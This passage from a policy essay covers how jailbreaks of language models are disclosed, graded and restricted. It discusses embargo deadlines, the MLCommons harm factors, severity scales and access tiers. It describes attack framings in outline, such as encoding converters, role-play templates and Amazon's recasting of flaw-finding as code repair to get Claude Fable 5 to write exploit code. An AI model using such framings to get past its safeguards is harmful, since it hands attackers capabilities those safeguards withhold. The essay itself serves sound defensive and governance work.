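The tool went online as a demonstration in July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that it sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but Zhu and colleagues say that only a few organisations receive its reports so far. The tool's developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. It doesn't judge severity, enforce deadlines or make companies reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do that work, much as CERT/CC does for software.

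### What a maintainer has to settle

A maintainer needs a private way to receive new attacks, since submitting one through a public code repository makes it public. The maintainer should also ask contributors whether they have signed an NDA and who they have already told about the attack.

He then has to find out **who is affected**. Suppose the new encoding works on the shop's assistant, on the commercial model behind it and on an open-weight model from another company. The shop's developer can take the discount code out of the system prompt, the company that makes the commercial model can retrain it or change its filters, and businesses that run the open-weight model can add their own filters. All of them need to know about the attack, but they need different details.

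Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testing which models an attack affects by trying to get harmful replies breaks many companies' usage policies, and that promises not to sue well-meaning researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Researchers can reduce that risk by testing whether the attack reveals a harmless secret instead, such as an invented discount code. They may also not know whose model an application uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either pass reports on to the model's developer or tell researchers which AI services they depend on.

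The next thing to settle is **whether anyone can fix it**, because that determines what a delay would achieve.

| Who can do something | What waiting achieves | What the maintainer could release |
|---|---|---|
| One company can remove the flaw | It protects users until the fix is ready | The full test, once the fix is out |
| Several companies can make the attack less reliable | It gives them time to retrain models and adjust filters | The technique after a common deadline, with prompts that still work held back for longer |
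| Users can protect themselves by changing a setting | It gives the supplier time to prepare instructions | The test and the instructions together |
| Nobody can change the copies in circulation | It gives businesses time to add filters or switch models | A general warning first, and code later if defenders need it to check their filters |

The maintainer should also set a deadline in his first message and give every company the same date. The AI Security Institute allowed at least six weeks, and software embargoes have often lasted a few months, so a deadline in that range is a sensible starting point for an ordinary attack. He can extend it once if a company shows what it is doing and names a new date. If attackers are already using the technique, he has good reason to shorten the deadline, because secrecy then mostly keeps defenders from testing for it.

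Waiting until every company has fixed a jailbreak sets a poor deadline for adding it, because one slow company could delay the test for all the others and some models will never get a fix. The maintainer can instead use the embargo to check partial fixes. If he tries 20 new wordings on the updated model and reports the results, the company will know whether it has blocked the technique or only the original message.

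Finally, the maintainer has to decide in advance what to do if nobody answers. Rivasseau's experience suggests trying a second channel and then individual staff, although a maintainer shouldn't have to search research papers for email addresses. He can also ask CERT/CC for help or send the report through FLARE-AI. A dated record of these attempts will let others judge whether he gave the company a fair chance.

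A company that hasn't replied may still be working on a fix, as Anthropic and Google may have been, so the maintainer should normally wait until the deadline. After that, the maintainer should be free to add the attack even without a reply. In the shop example, the maintainer could add the encoding converter with a harmless seed request and leave out the messages that got the real code. Attackers would learn the technique, but the shop's developer could test for it and protect the code without waiting for the company that trained the model.

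## Stricter rules for grave harms, and who may use the tool

The maintainer could add the encoding converter after the deadline because the worst likely result was some leaked discount codes. If the same encoding got a commercial model to help someone make a nerve agent, few people would want him to follow the same timetable. The encoding would be just as new in both cases, and just as public once somebody had written about it, so a rule based only on publicity would treat them the same.

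### Judging a release by its worst realistic outcome

MLCommons faced this problem with its jailbreak benchmark, which covers harms from defamation to indiscriminate weapons. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, since nobody can withdraw a result that other people have copied. They also judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, rather than the harm it would typically cause. The table applies their six factors to three kinds of harm, though another toolmaker might dispute some of the entries.

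| Factor | Insults | Weapons of mass destruction | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually low, though sustained abuse can be serious | Extreme | Extreme |
| Scale | A few people at a time, or more with automation | Thousands of people or more | Many children, and software can produce images in bulk |
| Reversibility | Often possible to delete or correct | None for the dead | Copies can circulate for decades |
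| Lawful purpose | Fiction, satire, training moderators | Medicine, energy and defence use some of the same science | None |
| Whether attackers lack information | No | Often, along with materials and skill | No, since the output is itself the harm |
| Skill of likely attackers | Anyone can do it | Few people are capable today | Little skill is enough |

Maple and colleagues examined two categories especially closely. Help with indiscriminate weapons could have catastrophic results that are hard to contain, and lack of specialist knowledge is one of the main obstacles for attackers. Child sexual exploitation is the only category in the benchmark whose content has no lawful purpose.

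These reasons lead to different restrictions. For weapons, toolmakers should mainly withhold anything that supplies or checks technical knowledge, such as successful replies, reference answers and a judge that verifies each step. For child abuse material, nobody should collect or share successful replies. For insults, the ordinary rule about public techniques is probably enough.

A graver harm doesn't always call for more secrecy. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that scores for each named model would be valuable to organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation. Such an organisation could, for example, press the developer of the worst-scoring model to fix it. Scores are also much less useful to an offender than prompts. MLCommons expects to publish the scores in later versions.

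Other makers have made different choices about what to publish, even for weapons. MLCommons withholds both the attack prompts and each model's weapons score. FAR.AI withheld the successful prompts but named the models that failed. It also warned, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), that attackers can move on to the next model when one refuses. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark that covers weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and financial crime, has more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts, 500 of them in a public dataset. Naming a weak model is easier to justify if the publicity makes its developer improve the safeguards. Publishing prompts needs a stronger justification, because people can use them directly.

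The MLCommons standard depends heavily on the word "realistic", because a toolmaker who counted every theoretical harm, such as a template for insults helping to start a riot, would publish nothing. For weapons, though, considering only typical users would be a worse mistake. Even if 99,999 of 100,000 people who try a weapons prompt are curious or testing a model, the remaining person matters more than all the others.

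### Techniques that work on more than one harm

The six factors help to sort harms, but the same technique can be used for different harms. For example, if a tool includes a role-play template with a request for an insult, a user can replace that request with one about weapons. If the template is a universal jailbreak, the model will answer that too. Leaving grave requests out of the tool therefore protects less than it seems to, because attackers can write their own.

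A technique that works on mild requests may succeed much less often on grave ones, as Polyakov and Kuznetsov found with GPT-5.4. But even a success rate like the 12% they measured for weapons is high for a grave harm, because an attacker can keep trying.

FAR.AI's results suggest that more skillfully designed jailbreaks work in more domains. The combinations its expert designed were far more likely than random ones to work in at least three of the five domains tested. All five domains involved grave harms, so the results aren't evidence of how often a jailbreak that produces insults would also work for weapons.

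Before releasing each powerful new technique, a toolmaker can have vetted testers try it on grave requests, then classify it by the most harmful response it gets. If it gets only insults, the maker can treat it as an ordinary jailbreak, but if it gets weapons advice from a model on a company's servers, the maker should report it and wait for a fix. This is more practical than applying the strictest rule to every technique, which would exclude most of the attacks defenders need.

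With an open-weight model, the maker also has to consider what information the model can provide. A small model that complies with every request may still be unable to give useful advice about nerve agents. The classification can become outdated when a more capable model comes out, so somebody has to repeat the test.

The maker could also program the tool to accept only approved seed requests. That can work if the maker runs the tool on its own servers, but anyone who downloads an open-source version can remove the check.

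### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A dispute in June 2026 involved a similar problem, how to judge a jailbreak from a mild demonstration. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

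Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to find software flaws by presenting the task as ordinary code repair. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is said to have discussed the issue with US officials.

On 12 June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the controls didn't cover.

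Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to ITPro, Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of leading models.

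On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable was available again the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests and replies. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

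The retests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because a demonstration on easy flaws shows only the minimum it can do. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe trying it on harder targets.

The exploit code is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor. In its later account of Fable's safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects to block. Calling the jailbreak minor makes sense only if severity depends on how much more attackers gain from it than from other tools, rather than on the kind of task.

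Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor and the government's response excessive, but acknowledges that this judgment is based on very limited knowledge of the specifics.

The government handled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differently. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a security policy bulletin from disclose.io, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks before the model's public release. Some let the model carry out long tasks by itself, and testers often developed them within hours. The White House still cleared a wider release on 8 July. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the institute had privileged access that ordinary attackers don't have, and OpenAI may have improved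 its safeguards before the launch. But a narrow jailbreak led to one model's suspension while universal jailbreaks didn't stop another's release, and the public had no common scale for comparing the jailbreaks.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It grades a jailbreak on four axes:

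- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to separate good results from bad ones.
- **Breadth** is how many targets or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
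- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little work it takes to get from knowing the technique to carrying out an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0 (informational). Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level, up to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

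The grader can then raise the provisional level but can't lower it. A narrow jailbreak might deserve a higher level because it has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, because nobody can fix it soon, or because it is more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a model did the same today, attackers would gain nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

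A public technique is easier to justify including in a tool under the inclusion rule, but it gets the scale's highest score for discoverability. These are consistent because the scale measures how urgently a developer should respond to a jailbreak, while the rule concerns how much danger a tool adds. A toolmaker could use the scale for both purposes by grading a technique before and after releasing it in a tool. If the technique is already well known and easy to use, including it won't change its scores for discoverability or ease of use. If it is obscure or difficult, including it would raise one or both.

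#### What remains disputed

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the scale rates each of four factors from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the scale yet.

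Adding scores can rank a weak jailbreak above a powerful one. On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak that offers slightly more than existing tools but is famous, easy to use and broad would get 1 + 3 + 3 + 3, or 10 points. A jailbreak that gives attackers the model's full abilities but is hard to find, hard to use and limited in scope would get 3 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 6. The Forum reduces this problem by making capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Anthropic's draft would let a grader raise the level of the powerful jailbreak, but not lower the level of the weak one.

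Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools also makes one company's rating depend on other companies' safeguards. If someone releases an open-weight model that writes a certain kind of malware for anyone who asks, jailbreaks that get the same malware out of better-protected models offer no capability gain. This correctly measures marginal uplift, but it could give every developer an excuse to wait for the others to improve.

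Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale, but want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert when a developer grades a jailbreak of its own model. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to publish how often it did so.

A shared scale wouldn't necessarily bind governments. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for judging models' cyber risks, but doesn't plan to publish the details. Secrecy may help the government keep an advantage in cyber operations. But a developer could then rate a jailbreak low on the shared scale and still lose permission to sell the model, and outsiders couldn't tell which judgment was better.

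Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so neither would register that a technique works for insults and nerve agents as well. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* offers a score that partly does:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and gives answers of 80% quality. It scores 6.95 out of 10. The formula gives higher scores to jailbreaks that work on more subjects, but it has no term for how much an answer adds to what attackers already have. A toolmaker concerned about universal jailbreaks would need to measure both.

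### Restricting who can use a tool

A toolmaker can limit who gets a dangerous technique instead of leaving it out. The Fable suspension showed that this works only if the supplier can tell users apart. Otherwise, everyone may lose access.

| Restriction | What it mainly stops | What can get around it | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Law-abiding customers testing other people's systems without permission | A false statement, or another tool | Testers who can't get permission |
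| Gated dataset | Casual downloading | An approved user who shares the file | People without an employer or university to vouch for them |
| Verified users | Anonymous attackers | A dishonest employee or a stolen account | Independent testers and new firms |
| Hosted testing | Copying the attacks | A fake target that records them | Testers who can't pay or can't send data to an outside company |

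**Terms of use** take the least effort to impose and depend most on users' honesty. OpenAI limits customers of its managed red-teaming service to assets they own or have permission to test. Customers also need OpenAI's written permission before they use the service to analyse or report flaws in open-source or other third-party code. These terms give OpenAI grounds to remove a customer who breaks them, but they could also stop a volunteer from checking a small open-source project, though most volunteers couldn't use this enterprise service anyway.

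Terms of use can't do much to prevent misuse of freely downloadable tools. An open-source licence by definition can't forbid particular uses, so a maker who wants to ban attacks has to give up the open-source label. Such a ban could deter companies with lawyers, but it won't deter criminals who already intend to break into a system.

**Gated datasets**, such as SORRY-Bench, require people to request access before downloading. A gate gives the maker a record of who has the data and keeps it away from programs that copy public web pages into training sets. However, the maker can't stop an approved user from passing the file on. The maker could trace leaks by giving each user a slightly different copy, but only after the prompts were out.

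Verification can be much stricter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a three-tier programme that controls access to Claude's cyber abilities. A toolmaker could use a similar system to control access to a red-teaming tool.

Defense Access is for investigating incidents, analysing malware and checking for flaws. Businesses, universities and small security firms can apply, as can individuals with a record of reporting vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Specialized Access is for a few organisations with authority to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

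Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with each tier's safeguards on ten simulated cyber operations, trying each one five times:

| Access | Attempts that hit a block | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Individuals can't currently get Red Team Access, however good their record. An independent tester who qualifies for Defense Access would have a tool that succeeded in 8% of these attempts, while a security firm could get one that succeeded in 68%. The difference was intentional, because the operations went beyond what the lower tier is for. But criminals don't have to stay within a tier, and people who test for free or on a small budget can't try the attacks that a well-funded criminal might use.

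The programme also requires data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse. This is reasonable, but a tester who has promised a client strict confidentiality may be unable to agree to it. Anthropic makes a temporary exception for organisations it has already approved to use certain models without retention, and plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control, but neither arrangement helps a tester who works alone.

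**Hosted testing** keeps the attacks on the toolmaker's servers. The shop's developer would enter the address of her assistant, and the service would attack it and send back the scores without showing her the prompts. An attacker could abuse this by entering the address of a program that records every message it receives. Proof of ownership wouldn't stop him, because he would own that program. The service would have to check that the target was a genuine product, or use its most dangerous prompts only on models it runs itself.

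Even then, the shop's developer needs to know more than the score. If she learns only that 28% of encoding attacks worked, she may not be able to reproduce the failure or check a fix. The service could let her retest after each change, or show her only the prompts with harmless seed requests.

Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how serious the harm is. Suppose 1,000 people apply to use a set of attack prompts, and five of them want to misuse it. A check that catches four of the five but wrongly rejects 10% of the others would turn away about 100 honest testers. That may be worthwhile if the prompts get a model to give weapons advice, but not if they get it to give out discount codes.

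Restrictions also work only if the four attackers have no easy alternative. The background checks on Cobalt Strike's buyers were weak because attackers had one. Restrictions therefore make most sense for material that isn't available elsewhere, such as a tested set of prompts that still work.

Toolmakers can turn away fewer honest people by accepting a record of responsible reports instead of requiring an employer, offering free hosted tests to small organisations and letting rejected applicants appeal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle jailbreak reports and verify the people who submit them. If toolmakers accepted its checks, researchers would have to prove their identity only once.

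Countries can be shut out too. In July, the European Commission presented a plan for a European approach to "structured access" to advanced AI for cybersecurity, along with a secure testing platform. *Policy Pulse* interprets this as an attempt to make European organisations less dependent on American decisions about access. If a toolmaker let one government approve all its users, testers in other countries would be similarly dependent on that government.

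### Criminal law on dual-use tools

Permission from a toolmaker doesn't make a test legal. Most countries prohibit breaking into computers, and some laws also cover the tools used to do it. Whether those laws apply generally depends on the tool's purpose and the intentions of the people who make or supply it, so making or supplying a tool can be a crime even if the technique it uses is public.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, in force since 2004, requires countries that join to criminalise making, selling or distributing certain programs. It covers programs designed or adapted primarily for illegal access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems, if the person intends someone to use them for those crimes. The article explicitly excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. Countries can opt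 out of much of it, but they must still criminalise selling or distributing passwords and similar access codes for use in those crimes.

This fits tools such as garak fairly well, since their makers designed them for testing. It also fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. Making an AI agent send out another customer's records could amount to illegal access, but making a chatbot write an insult isn't one of the four crimes. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions may break other laws, but Article 6 isn't mainly about harmful content.

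Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006, goes further by making it an offence to supply an "article", including a program or data, while believing that someone is likely to use it for one of the Act's hacking offences. It is also an offence to make or supply one intending someone to use it that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

The section doesn't repeat the treaty's explicit exception for authorised testing. The word "likely" creates a risk of prosecution for the maker of a popular tool, who may expect at least one of its thousands of users to misuse it. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales reduces this risk by having them consider whether the article is widely used for legitimate purposes and available through legitimate channels. A general encoding converter should do well on those questions. A log of messages that still extract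 customers' addresses from one named shop's assistant would do much worse, particularly if the maker advertised it to fraudsters.

British security researchers have campaigned for a legal defence for good-faith work, but as of July 2026 *Policy Pulse* described the reform as stalled. A separate cyber security bill was moving through Parliament, but it concerned the resilience of important services. Supporters of reform also complained that the proposed defence was too narrow because it would exclude bug-bounty hunting and writing code that demonstrates a flaw.

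Child abuse imagery is harder still, because the test itself can produce illegal material. In the UK, making or possessing an indecent image of a child is a crime even if a computer generated it, as long as it looks like a photograph. A tester who gets an image generator to make such an image commits this offence, even if they own the generator or have the developer's permission.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed changing this through the Crime and Policing Bill. AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, could get authorisation to test whether models produce this material. The same bill contained a new offence covering AI tools made or adapted to generate it. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of 2025, so a tester relying on the exemption would first need to confirm that it is in force and covers her. An exemption for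 authorised bodies would not cover an independent tester.

She can still do some useful work without producing images. If the developer disconnects the image generator, she can check whether the filters block a prohibited request before it would reach the generator. This shows whether the first safeguard failed, though not what the generator would have drawn. Text-only tests like MLCommons's also avoid the laws on images, although some countries prohibit written abuse material as well. A toolmaker with users in several countries should therefore take legal advice before including even a text test for this harm, and should restrict image tests to organisations with explicit legal authority to run them.
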